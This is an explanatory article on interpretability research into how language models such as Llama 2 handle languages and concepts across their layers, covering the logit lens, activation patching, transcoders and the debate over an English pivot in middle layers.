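# How multilingual processing is laid out across the layers of language models

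## How can one tell which layer of a model handles language and which handles meaning?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most of these models learn from text that is largely English, yet they can usually answer in French or Chinese when a user writes in that language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text of Llama 2, a family of models Meta published in 2023, was 89.7 percent English, 0.17 percent German and 0.13 percent Chinese. The training text came to two trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so even the German share was 3.4 billion tokens. One network had to learn German along with everything else.

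A language model is a stack of layers, and every text passes through them in the same order. Several lines of evidence suggest that the first and last layers handle the words of a particular language, while the middle layers represent meanings that languages share, often in a form closer to English than to any other language. Experiments have to determine how strictly this division holds and where the lean towards English comes from. Multilingual processing may also be just one case of a general scheme in which models turn tokens into meanings, compute with them, and turn the result back into tokens.

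Telling which layers handle language and which handle meaning requires looking at the numbers inside the network, not just the model's answers. Each method of examining those numbers supports only some conclusions.

### From tokens to a prediction

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which in Llama 2 come from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. The English word "flower" is a single token, while the French "nuage" (cloud) starts with the fragment "nu". The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 and 8,192 in the largest. The vector then passes through the layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest, and its length stays the same.

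A hidden state, which some papers call a latent, is the vector a model computes for one token position after a given layer. Models have different numbers of layers, so layers are easier to compare across models by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

Each layer adds something to the hidden state and never replaces it outright:

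h(j) = h(j−1) + f_j(h(j−1))

Here h(j) is the hidden state after layer j, and f_j stands for whatever layer j computes. The formula is shorthand, because f_j also takes in the hidden states of earlier positions in the text. It has two parts. Attention brings in information from those earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms what has collected at a single position. If one writes the rule out for a model with m layers, the last hidden state is simply a long sum:

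h(m) = h(0) + f_1(h(0)) + f_2(h(1)) + … + f_m(h(m−1))

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. So something that layer 2 writes into the stream can still be there at layer 30, even if no layer in between has used it.

At the top, the model multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding, a matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, z = U·h(m), contains one score per token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

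P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The hidden state at position i begins as a representation of token i and has to end as a prediction of token i+1. When a prompt asks for the Chinese translation of a French word, the hidden state therefore starts by representing French and ends by predicting Chinese. The question of which layer handles language thus has two parts, one about the input language and one about the output language.

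### Reading a hidden state early

A hidden state from a middle layer has the same length as the final one, so researchers can also multiply it by the unembedding matrix U. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Wendler and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt that lists French words with their Chinese translations and ends with "fleur". The final layer of Llama 2 correctly ranks 花 first, but the lens shows "flower" in the middle layers.

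The method needs no training and takes minutes to run, which explains much of its popularity, but it is rather fragile. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2, the model on which it was introduced in 2020. However, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, could not get plausible predictions from several other models, including the multilingual model BLOOM. In BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. The lens also gives some vocabulary items systematically more probability than the final layer does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers, whereas the same measure between the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family was 0.0068 bits. Such a bias is a problem when testing whether middle layers favour English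 words.

Belrose and colleagues attribute part of the problem to drift, meaning that different layers can encode the same thing in different directions. To correct for this, their tuned lens learns a matrix A_j and a vector b_j for each layer and applies the unembedding to A_j·h(j) + b_j. They fit A_j and b_j so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, which greatly reduces both the bias and the errors.

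Wendler and colleagues had good reason to use the logit lens, even though it is cruder than the tuned lens. If the final prediction is Chinese, the tuned lens learns to map every middle layer to Chinese, including any layer that holds something closer to English. Its training would therefore erase the signal they were looking for. However, an English word in the logit lens could still reflect a quirk of the lens rather than the hidden state, and more readings from the lens can't settle which it is.

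### Changing a hidden state

Activation patching is an experiment in which researchers change one part of a model's internal state and observe what follows. *PatchLens* (2026) contrasts this kind of intervention with reading the internal state.

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a target prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the hidden state with the saved one.
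3. Let the remaining layers run as normal and look at the output.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied vector held enough information about the landmark to cause the shift. Researchers usually repeat this at every layer to find where the copy starts to change the answer.

Activation patching swaps a model's internal states from one prompt into its run on another, and what it tests depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a prompt about the Colosseum as an example. Swapping in states from a prompt about the Louvre locates where the model processes the landmark. Swapping in states from an Italian version, "Il Colosseo è dentro", keeps the landmark fixed and locates where the model stores the language of the prompt. Patching is well suited to separating language from meaning because it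 can vary one while holding the other fixed.

Activation patching results are easy to misread, though. Copying an internal state from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether that state is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two components can each do a job alone, disrupting one changes nothing, and one could wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Real models do contain such backups. In one study that they cite, when the researchers disabled a component, others compensated for about 70 percent of the effect.

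A successful patch of the hidden state at layer 20 shows that the information was present by that layer, but not that layer 20 produced it, because the hidden state combines the outputs of layers 1 to 20. The result is also evidence only about the kind of prompt tested, which in this literature is often a list of single words to translate.

### Breaking the activity into parts

Patching a whole hidden state copies thousands of numbers at once, so identifying the information they carry requires smaller units. Single numbers in the vector work poorly as units because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more properties than they have dimensions, so the representations have to overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units that respond to one recognisable property of the text, such as being in French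 or being about a season.

Sparse autoencoders are a standard way to find features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large set. A penalty for using many features at once makes the individual features interpretable. These features describe what is present at one point in the model. A transcoder instead learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so its features represent steps in a computation.

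*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, took this further with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with these features lets researchers draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate output tokens, and an edge's weight is the activity of its source feature times the strength of the connection. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and from there to the output "DAG".

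To compare languages, one can draw such graphs for the same sentence in several languages and see which features recur. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, also score each feature individually. They count how many text samples in each of five languages activate it, convert the counts to shares p, and compute the entropy −Σ p·log p, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that fires only on Arabic scores 0, and one that fires equally often in all five languages scores 1. A high score does not guarantee a shared meaning, since a feature for quotation marks would also score high, so one still has to look at what the feature responds to.

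The graphs describe an imperfect stand-in for the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model on prompts that the model got right without being very sure, and the stand-in gave the same next token half of the time. To make up the difference on a particular prompt, they add error nodes, which have effects but no explanation. They also hold attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. For example, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War did not show how the model picked 1945. Features can also be too narrow. In a set of twelve prompts that all led to the word "during", no single feature was active on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they then check by suppressing or boosting features in the real model. The graphs'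 estimates of how strongly one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the effects of removing features, which is decent but far from a guarantee that any one estimate is right.

### Readable, used and shared

The claim that layer 20 "represents French" could mean that one can tell from the layer's activations that the text is French, or that later layers use that information. Someone who denies the claim might mean that layer 20's activations are much the same for French as for English. People often confuse these claims, and distinguishing them resolves much of the apparent disagreement in the literature.

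Language is readable at a layer if it can be recovered from the hidden states, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from them. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control with random labels, because a powerful enough classifier can find patterns in noise. Even when a probe clearly succeeds, it shows only that the information is present, and that information may be left over from earlier layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists information, such as syntactic trees, that probes have recovered from the residual stream and that goes beyond the model's next-token predictions.

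A layer's language information is used if changing it changes what the model does. Patching tests this, and so does amnesic probing, which finds the direction w that a probe relies on and removes it from the hidden state:

h′ = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²)·w

If removing information from a layer makes the output worse, the model was using that information, provided that the removal affected nothing else. If the output stays the same, the test is largely inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or have another way to produce the output.

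A layer represents meaning in a shared way if the same meaning produces similar hidden states in any language. The language can still be identifiable from those states. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2020) showed this with two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. A simple classifier identified a sentence's language, out of 73, with 95 to 96 percent accuracy. But searching for the vector closest to a sentence's own among 3,000 sentences in another language found the correct translation 78 percent of the time with mBERT and 88 percent with XLM-R, without any training on translations. The researchers explain this by treating a sentence's vector as roughly the sum of a language part and a meaning part. When they subtracted each language's average vector, their estimate of the language part, translation matching rose to 84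 percent for mBERT and 92 percent for XLM-R, while language identification fell to about 85 percent.

A probe that detects French in a middle layer is not evidence against shared meaning there. The representations of two translations can also be close together while later layers use the small remaining difference, and testing whether they do requires an intervention.

### What the encoder models had shown

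Both of those models are encoders, which read a whole sentence at once and learn by filling in words hidden during training. Most early evidence on layers and languages comes from them. In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) replaced pairs of layers in the 12-layer mBERT with random values, trained the model further on English grammatical parsing, and then tested it on English and other languages. Randomizing layers 1 and 2 lowered the parsing score by 0.96 points in English and by an average of 15.77 points in the other languages. Randomizing layers 11 and 12 lowered it by 0.09 points in English and slightly raised it in the other languages. They concluded that the lower layers bring languages into alignment and the upper ones work on the task regardless of language. Similarity between English and Russian sentences rose up to layer 5 and then declined. Libovický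 and colleagues had found the best translation matching at layer 8, and *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) reports the best word matching at layers 8 to 10 with a drop at the very end, perhaps because guessing a hidden word is a task in a specific language. The exact depths differ between studies, which is unsurprising because they measured different things, but in all of them the early layers are the more language-specific ones. These studies could not show how a model behaves when it has to write an answer, token by token, in a language set by the prompt.

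## What do Llama's middle layers predict when the prompt is not in English?

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues used Llama 2 to test whether a model trained mostly on English translates a non-English prompt into English, works out the answer in English, and translates it back. Many researchers and journalists already assumed this. The assumption had some basis, because models often do better on non-English questions when they are made to translate them into English first. If Llama 2 did the same internally, English phrasing could carry over into its answers in every other language.

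They applied the logit lens to each layer at the last position of a prompt to see which language the predictions were in. This requires identifying a token's language, which is surprisingly hard.

### Prompts with one right answer

Many tokens belong to several languages. For example, the token "an" is common in English, French and German. So Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts where the next token is easy to guess and belongs to only one language.

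Their translation prompt is the list that ends with "fleur". It has four solved examples (such as "neige", snow, with 雪) and stops just after the quotation mark that opens the Chinese answer, where the model should continue with 花. The repetition prompt has the same layout with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy the word. The cloze prompt gives two solved examples and then a sentence with a missing word, such as one about the thing people use to play soccer and basketball (a ball). GPT-4 wrote the cloze sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages.

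Chinese suits this experiment because it has no spaces between words and many of its words are a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues used 139 single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, that also have a single-token English translation. The lens can therefore give the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at any layer. If the answer took three tokens, the lens would show only the first, which could begin many other words.

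They could not avoid some of this ambiguity in the other languages, so the Chinese results are the cleanest. They used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these split into fragments, so they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could start the word. For example, "f", "fl" and "flow" all count towards "flower". They dropped any word that starts with the same fragment as its English translation, such as "photographier", because the fragment would count for both languages.

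### From "fleur" to 花

Wendler and colleagues ran the prompts through all three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The switch from "flower" to 花 on the "fleur" prompt was typical. Across the translation prompts, the lens gave the source-language word, such as "fleur", a probability of zero at every layer.

Across 353 prompts that translate German, French or Russian into Chinese, the average probabilities follow the same pattern in every model size. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent gets any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English probability rises steeply and then declines. The Chinese probability grows slowly, overtakes the English, and rises sharply in the last five layers. The same pattern appeared with cloze prompts, in Mistral-7B, which is not a Llama model, and in translation into Estonian, a language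 with so little training data that only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token.

A second measure is the entropy of the lens's prediction, here in bits: if n tokens are equally likely, it is log₂ n. In the 70-billion-parameter model, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

- Layers 1 to 40 have an entropy of about 14 bits, as if some 16,000 tokens were equally likely. The maximum for Llama 2's vocabulary is 15 bits, so the lens shows close to nothing.
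- Layers 41 to 70 have an entropy of 1 to 2 bits, the equivalent of two to four equally likely tokens, and English is ahead.
- Layers 71 to 80 also have low entropy, and Chinese is ahead.

In relative depth, the lens starts to give meaningful words at 0.5 and the language changes at about 0.88.

They also mapped these predictions for German-to-Chinese prompts, placing a hidden state close to a token if the lens gave that token a high probability. The English words formed one cluster and the Chinese words another, and the path from layer 1 to layer 80 went through the English cluster first. The clusters suggest that a middle-layer state raises the probability of English words in general, not just the correct one.

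### How much of a hidden state the lens reads

The lens scores token t by taking the dot product of the hidden state and u_t, the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Any part of the hidden state at right angles to u_t doesn't affect the score. In Llama 2 the rows span the whole space, so no direction is at right angles to all of them. But the rows are spread very unevenly. A quarter of the principal components (directions ranked by how much the rows vary along them) account for half of the variation, so much of a hidden state can have little effect on the scores.

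To measure this, Wendler and colleagues defined token energy. With v tokens in the vocabulary, the squared token energy of a hidden state h is

E(h)² = [ (1/v) Σ_t cos²(h, u_t) ] / [ (1/v²) Σ_s Σ_t cos²(u_s, u_t) ]

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and a token vector, and the denominator is the same average between pairs of token vectors. An energy of 100 percent means the hidden state is as close to the token vectors as a typical token vector is. An energy of 0 means it is orthogonal to all of them, so the lens cannot decode a token from it.

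In the 70-billion-parameter model, token energy stayed around 20 percent up to layer 70, then rose to about 30 percent just as Chinese overtook English. Because the formula defines the square of token energy, the average squared cosine more than doubled, from about 4 percent to 9 percent of the token-to-token value. The paper's explanation is that the middle layers hold information about the context and the target language that later layers need, and that the last layers discard whatever does not help pick the next token.

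A state with so little token energy can give such a confident prediction because the vectors are long. After Llama 2's normalisation, a hidden state in this model has a length of about 90. Token vectors have a length of about 1.5, so a token whose vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with the hidden state gets a score of nearly 14. After the softmax, that token is about 900,000 times as likely as a token at right angles to the hidden state. It would get about 96 percent of the probability even if 32,000 other tokens were at right angles.

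### An English prediction from a state with no language

Wendler and colleagues illustrate their interpretation with a three-dimensional sketch. The version below adds purely illustrative numbers. The first axis is language, with English negative and Chinese positive. The second is the concept, with flower positive and stone negative. The third is everything else the model represents. Token vectors have length 1 and hidden states have length 13.

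| Token | Token vector | Early state (0, 0, 13) | Middle state A (0, 5, 12) | Middle state B (−3, 4, 12) | Late state (10.4, 7.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 25% | 73% | 99% | under 0.1% |
| 花 (flower) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 25% | 27% | under 1% | over 99.9% |
| stone | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 25% | under 0.1% | under 1% | under 0.1% |
| 石 (stone) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 25% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

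The early state is at right angles to all four tokens, so they all score 0 and the lens gives them equal probability. Middle state A has a zero on the language axis, so it is no more English than Chinese. It scores 5 × 0.8 = 4 for "flower" and 5 × 0.6 = 3 for 花, which the softmax turns into 73 and 27 percent. "Flower" scores higher only because its vector points more directly along the concept axis, which Wendler and colleagues attribute to the amount of English in the training data. The late state has turned towards the Chinese side and lost its third component, so 花 gets nearly all the probability.

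Token energy in this example is 0 percent for the early state, 38 percent for both middle states and 100 percent for the late one. The real increase is much smaller, from 20 to 30 percent.

### Translation into English, or concepts near English

One reading of these results is that Llama 2 translates the prompt into English and then works in English, much as middle state B leans to the English side. The other is that the middle layers work in a concept space, a region of hidden states organised by meaning, and the English word for a concept happens to lie closest to it, as with middle state A. Wendler and colleagues prefer the second reading, though they still call English a pivot, more for meaning than for vocabulary.

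Token energy stays near 20 percent throughout the layers where English is most probable. This is the main reason given for doubting that the middle layers have settled on the English word "flower" as a finished answer. If they had, one would expect the hidden state to look ready to output a word, as it does in the last layers, when Chinese becomes most probable.

That is decent evidence against a model that completes an English answer and then starts over. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, in which the hidden state is marked as English and also holds a lot of other information. In the example above, states A and B have the same token energy and the same top token, although only B has an English component. Belrose and colleagues found that representations drift from layer to layer, so Llama 2's middle layers could also represent an English word along directions other than the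 word's output vector, and token energy would miss it. The energy only reaches 30 percent in the last phase, so the argument depends on a gap of ten percentage points. Experiments that patch the concept and the output language separately test the two readings more directly.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the English-centred reading. They had four later models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens at some layer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns appeared, but no English equivalents of grammatical words like "du" and "le". For Mandarin, the share of words with an English equivalent in the lens ranged from 41 percent in Aya-23-35B to 71 percent in Gemma-2-27B.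 Some of the matches in Dutch or German mean little, because words like "water" are spelled the same in English.

Schut and colleagues also tested steering vectors, which are differences between hidden states, for example between those for sentences about love and those for sentences about hate. Adding such a vector to the model's activations pushes its text towards a topic. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that in a truly universal space the source language should make little difference.

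That rules out a perfectly neutral concept space, but Wendler and colleagues never proposed one. A concept space that leans towards English would produce the same result, because an English sentence would then give the best estimate of where a concept lies. Schut and colleagues' evidence supports the English lean in longer texts and in more models, but doesn't show that the models translate anything. The disagreement has persisted. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) lists several groups that take English to be the language of reasoning in the middle layers, alongside the view that the concept space merely has an English bias.

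### The exception in the repetition task

When Llama 2 only had to copy a Chinese word, it mostly did not predict English first. The probability of Chinese rose together with that of English, or faster. For German, French and Russian, the probability of English still rose first, although that of the input language rose earlier than it did with translation and cloze prompts.

The appearance of English in the copying task is a little surprising, because the model has nothing to translate. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to interpret the examples before it can identify the task as copying, and that this happens in the concept space, where the closest words are English.

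They link the Chinese exception to tokenization. All of the Chinese words were single tokens by design, compared with 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. A model that has one token for a whole word can copy it more or less directly. If the word is split into pieces, the model may have to go through its meaning to find the first piece. On this account, languages whose words split into many tokens have two disadvantages, since they need more tokens for the same text and also take a longer route through a space with an English bias.

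The study's own Estonian results don't fit this explanation well. Nearly all of the Estonian words were split into several tokens, so we would expect a long detour through English. But on the repetition task, Estonian behaved more like Chinese than any other language did, and its probability was already higher than that of English in the middle layers. Single-token words may still matter, but something else must contribute, and the study did not vary the tokenization while keeping the language fixed.

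### What the logit lens leaves out

All of these curves come from the logit lens, which shows only what a hidden state would contribute to the next token, as Wendler and colleagues acknowledge. The lens misses everything else in the state, such as intermediate results or information for later positions, or picks it up as noise. At a token energy of 20 percent, that is most of the state. *PatchLens* also points out that information later layers rely on need not appear among the top tokens, and that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

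The lens is also least reliable in early layers, because their hidden states weren't trained to be decoded by the final unembedding. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers. In Llama 2, this problem affects the first phase most. The entropy of 14 bits in layers 1 to 40 shows that the lens recovers nothing there, but those layers may still hold plenty of information about the French word. Wendler and colleagues assume that they do, and that they join fragments into words and words into larger units.

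Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because they feared its training would erase any English phase. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, later compared it with the logit lens on the same hidden states, along with a third method that does not use the unembedding. The third method fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each language's hidden states at each layer, then calculates which language a new hidden state most probably belongs to.

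Most of the models in the study had 7 to 12 billion parameters, including the smallest Llama 2. On translation prompts with no English, the study again found that Llama 2 gives English words a high probability. This lean toward English was weaker in two more multilingual models, Aya-23 and Apertus.

The methods gave different results on exam-style questions in ten languages other than English. The raw logit lens gave much more weight to English than the cloud method, which uses the geometry of the same hidden states. This was especially true at relative depths of 0.5 to 0.75, where Wendler and colleagues saw English dominate. The tuned lens shifted probability towards the language of the question, so the worry that it partly learns the final language looks justified.

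Bayazit and colleagues say that without a known right answer they can't tell which method comes closest to what the model computes. They fitted the clouds to texts in each input language, so the cloud method is good at detecting traces of the input, whereas the lens measures which words are close to being output. A hidden state can carry clear traces of a Turkish question while its nearest output word is English. Even by the cloud method, when hidden states in Llama 2 looked like a language other than the question's, that language was sometimes English and sometimes another. Bayazit and colleagues also took their readings in the middle of each question, while Wendler and colleagues took theirs just before the answer.

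### Do frequent words get a head start?

The unembedding may also distort the result. English words are far more common in the training text than Chinese ones, so if the unembedding is biased toward common tokens, "flower" could score higher than 花 for reasons unrelated to meaning.

Such a preference exists, at least in the last layer. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, examined models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families and found in each a single direction d with a special property. Multiplying d by the unembedding and applying the softmax approximately reproduces how often each token occurs in a large text collection. A final hidden state can then be split into a part along d, of size λ, and the remainder, which gives

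P(t | context) ∝ f(t)^λ · L(t)

where f(t) is the frequency of token t and L(t) is what the context contributes. When λ is 0, frequency plays no role, and when λ is 1 it has its full weight. Liu and colleagues found that λ is high when the context is vague and falls as the context becomes more informative.

This can determine which of several sensible tokens ranks first. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got one arithmetic problem about sharing cookies wrong because it left out the host. After "There are 4 friends", it continued with a comma, although "invited", which leads to the right answer, had a probability of 16 percent. When Liu and colleagues cut λ to 65 percent of its original value, "invited" ranked first and the model solved the problem.

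The effect on "flower" and 花 could be large. Suppose the English word is 690 times as frequent as the Chinese one, the same as the ratio of English to Chinese in Llama 2's training text. With λ at 0.1, frequency alone would almost double the odds in favour of "flower". With λ at 0.5, it would multiply them by 26.

However, Liu and colleagues defined λ only for the final hidden state, did not study Llama 2, and took token frequencies from a collection of mostly English text. Their result makes a tilt towards English in the middle layers plausible, but does not show that it exists.

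There is also evidence against the idea that the logit lens, which Wendler and colleagues used, favours frequent tokens at every layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) compared how much probability the raw logit lens and the tuned lens give to frequent tokens in Pythia-6.9B. In early layers the logit lens gave them far less than the final layer does, and most of its top predictions were outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. With the tuned lens, more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third at the final layer. Gupta and colleagues trust the tuned lens here and think that early layers really do hold a guess based on frequency. The logit lens came closer to the final layer's probabilities with depth, though, so its early behaviour does little to rule out such a bias in the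 layers where English leads in Llama 2.

A preference for common tokens can't by itself produce "flower", because a lens that only followed frequency would show commas and "the". The hidden state must already contain information that picks out the concept. Also, if frequency were the main cause, the English lean should be strongest for grammatical words, which are the most frequent of all. Schut and colleagues found the opposite in Aya-23-35B and Llama-3.1-70B.

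*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) seems to contradict this last point. On prompts that translate English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the total probability that the logit lens assigned to English grammatical words rose from 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. But this total includes any English grammatical word, while Schut and colleagues looked for the English equivalent of the word the model went on to write. A general tendency to predict common English tokens would raise the total and could easily be missed in the word-by-word check. The English default can't be entirely an artifact of the lens, because patching experiments on the same prompts also placed its start at about layer 16. The source words in these prompts were English, though, which may have contributed to the default.

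So frequency probably can't explain why Llama 2's middle layers represent the right concept, but it may well account for part of the margin by which "flower" outscores 花. One could measure that part by removing the component along the frequency direction from Llama 2's middle-layer states and applying the logit lens again. If the gap between the two words shrank a lot, much of the English phase would come from the unembedding's bias toward common tokens, and less from where concepts lie in the model's representation space.

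## Can the concept and the output language be changed separately?

The logit lens shows which word a hidden state is closest to, but not how later layers use that state. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) therefore returned to the word-translation prompts with activation patching. If a model represents the concept and the output language separately, an experimenter should be able to change one partway through the layers without changing the other.

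### Swapping the last hidden state

The prompts have the same layout as in the Llama 2 study, with five solved translations before the new word. The source prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt for the Chinese translation of the French word "citron" (lemon). Dumas and colleagues patched the last token's hidden state from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used 200 pairs of prompts and numbered the layers from 0.

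The answer could then be "lemon" or "book", in Chinese or Italian. Many concepts have more than one word (French for "shop" can be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce"), so they counted every word that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, lists for a concept. They used only pairs of concepts whose words never began with the same token.

| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | What the copy changed |
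|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 (lemon, Chinese) | nothing |
| 12 to about 16 | limone (lemon, Italian) | the language |
| about 16 to 31 | libro (book, Italian) | the language and the concept |

When the last token's state at layer 12 is copied into the target run, it makes the model answer in Italian but does not yet contain the word to translate. The later layers of the target run still retrieve "citron" from its earlier position, so the model answers "limone". By about layer 16, the state also contains the concept, so copying it transfers both the concept and the output language.

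The output language is in place at a relative depth of about 0.4 and the concept at about 0.5. In the logit lens, however, Chinese overtook English only near the last layer. The model must therefore represent the output language through many layers where the lens shows English words, which supports the earlier suggestion that the lens misses information about the target language.

The first row could mean that the early states contain nothing about the task, or that later layers rewrite whatever the copy brought in. To find out, Dumas and colleagues copied states from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages, so that there was no output language to infer. Copying these states did no harm up to layer 11, so the last token's state probably has no information specific to the translation before then. It does contain something about the layout, since copying a state from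 a prompt with no solved examples lowered the probability of the right answer from layer 4 on. By then, the last token's state may mark the place where a translation belongs.

To find the layer at which the concept appears, they also inserted the source states into a prompt whose only task is to repeat a word, and could recover "libro" from layer 16 on. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the middle row of the table was less distinct, which suggests that these models work out the language and the concept in overlapping layers. The order may also depend on the task, since a parallel study of factual recall found the reverse.

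### Changing the concept alone

The fourth answer, "book" in Chinese, did not appear because the last token's state never held the new concept without the new language. To get it, Dumas and colleagues patched an earlier position instead, copying the state of the German word's last token onto the last token of "citron" at a chosen layer and every later layer. They included the later layers because the concept seems to reach the end of the prompt over several layers, roughly 16 to 20.

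The model gave "book" in Chinese with high probability whenever the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. The five French-to-Chinese examples still set the output language, and only the concept changed. If the replacement began later, information about "lemon" had already reached the end of the prompt.

Researchers have identified some of the components that carry the concept to the end of the prompt. Each layer's attention consists of several parallel units called heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words. Disabling the whole-word heads in Llama 2 7B damaged translation but not the copying of nonsense strings, and disabling the single-token heads did the reverse. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the whole-word heads output a word's meaning in a form that does not depend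 on its language.

### Two explanations

So an experimenter can change the concept and the output language separately, but Dumas and colleagues point out that two quite different mechanisms would allow this.

Under the independent hypothesis, the model turns "Buch" into the concept BOOK, which is the same for every input language, and then expresses BOOK in the output language. Under the entangled hypothesis, the model has a separate concept for each language, such as German-BOOK and French-BOOK, and translates directly between particular languages. Copying German-BOOK into a French-to-Chinese prompt would still produce the Chinese word for "book" if the model can translate German into Chinese.

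With ten languages, a model needs ten ways of expressing a concept if concepts are independent of language, but 90 ways of translating it, one for each ordered pair of languages, if concept and language are entangled. This is a reason to expect independence, but not evidence that models work this way.

Dumas and colleagues write the independent hypothesis as a sum. If z(C, ℓ) is the representation of concept C in language ℓ, then

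z(C, ℓ) = z_C + z_ℓ

Here z_C lies in some subspace U (a set of directions within the hidden state), and z_ℓ lies in U⊥, the directions at right angles to U. One can then replace either component without changing the other. If concept and language are entangled, no such split exists.

### The averaging test

The two hypotheses make different predictions about an average. If one takes the representations of a concept in k languages and averages them, the sum gives

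(1/k) Σ z(C, ℓ_i) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓi

The concept part is the same in every term, so it stays the same and only the language parts mix. The table shows this for made-up hidden states of three numbers. In the independent case, the first two numbers encode the concept and the third encodes the language.

| | German | Russian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: BOOK | (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0, −1) | (4, 0, 1) |
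| Independent: LEMON | (0, 4, 3) | (0, 4, −1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| Entangled: BOOK | (4, 0, 3) | (0, 4, −1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Entangled: LEMON | (0, 4, 3) | (4, 0, −1) | (2, 2, 1) |

In the entangled case, each language uses the first two numbers in its own way. German and Russian are each consistent, but averaging across them gives identical results for BOOK and LEMON, so no later layer could distinguish the two concepts. Real entanglement would probably be less extreme, but averaging should still damage the concept.

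Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's hidden states over five prompts with different language pairs. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They then patched the average onto the French word in a French-to-Chinese prompt. This gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than patching in the state from the German-to-Italian prompt alone.

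The gain could have come from smoothing out the effects of the particular examples in a prompt. So they also averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their solved examples, and found no gain. They propose that the model sometimes maps a word in one language to a slightly wrong concept, and that averaging with other languages reduces the error. In the numbers above, suppose that four languages give the concept part of BOOK as (4, 0) and a fifth gives (1, 3), which is closer to LEMON. The average is (3.4, 0.6), which is clearly BOOK. Averaging five prompts in the fifth language would give (1, 3) again.

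The design's one flaw is that Chinese was both the answer language and one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model had to produce. This may have raised that word's probability a little.

### Definitions and other models

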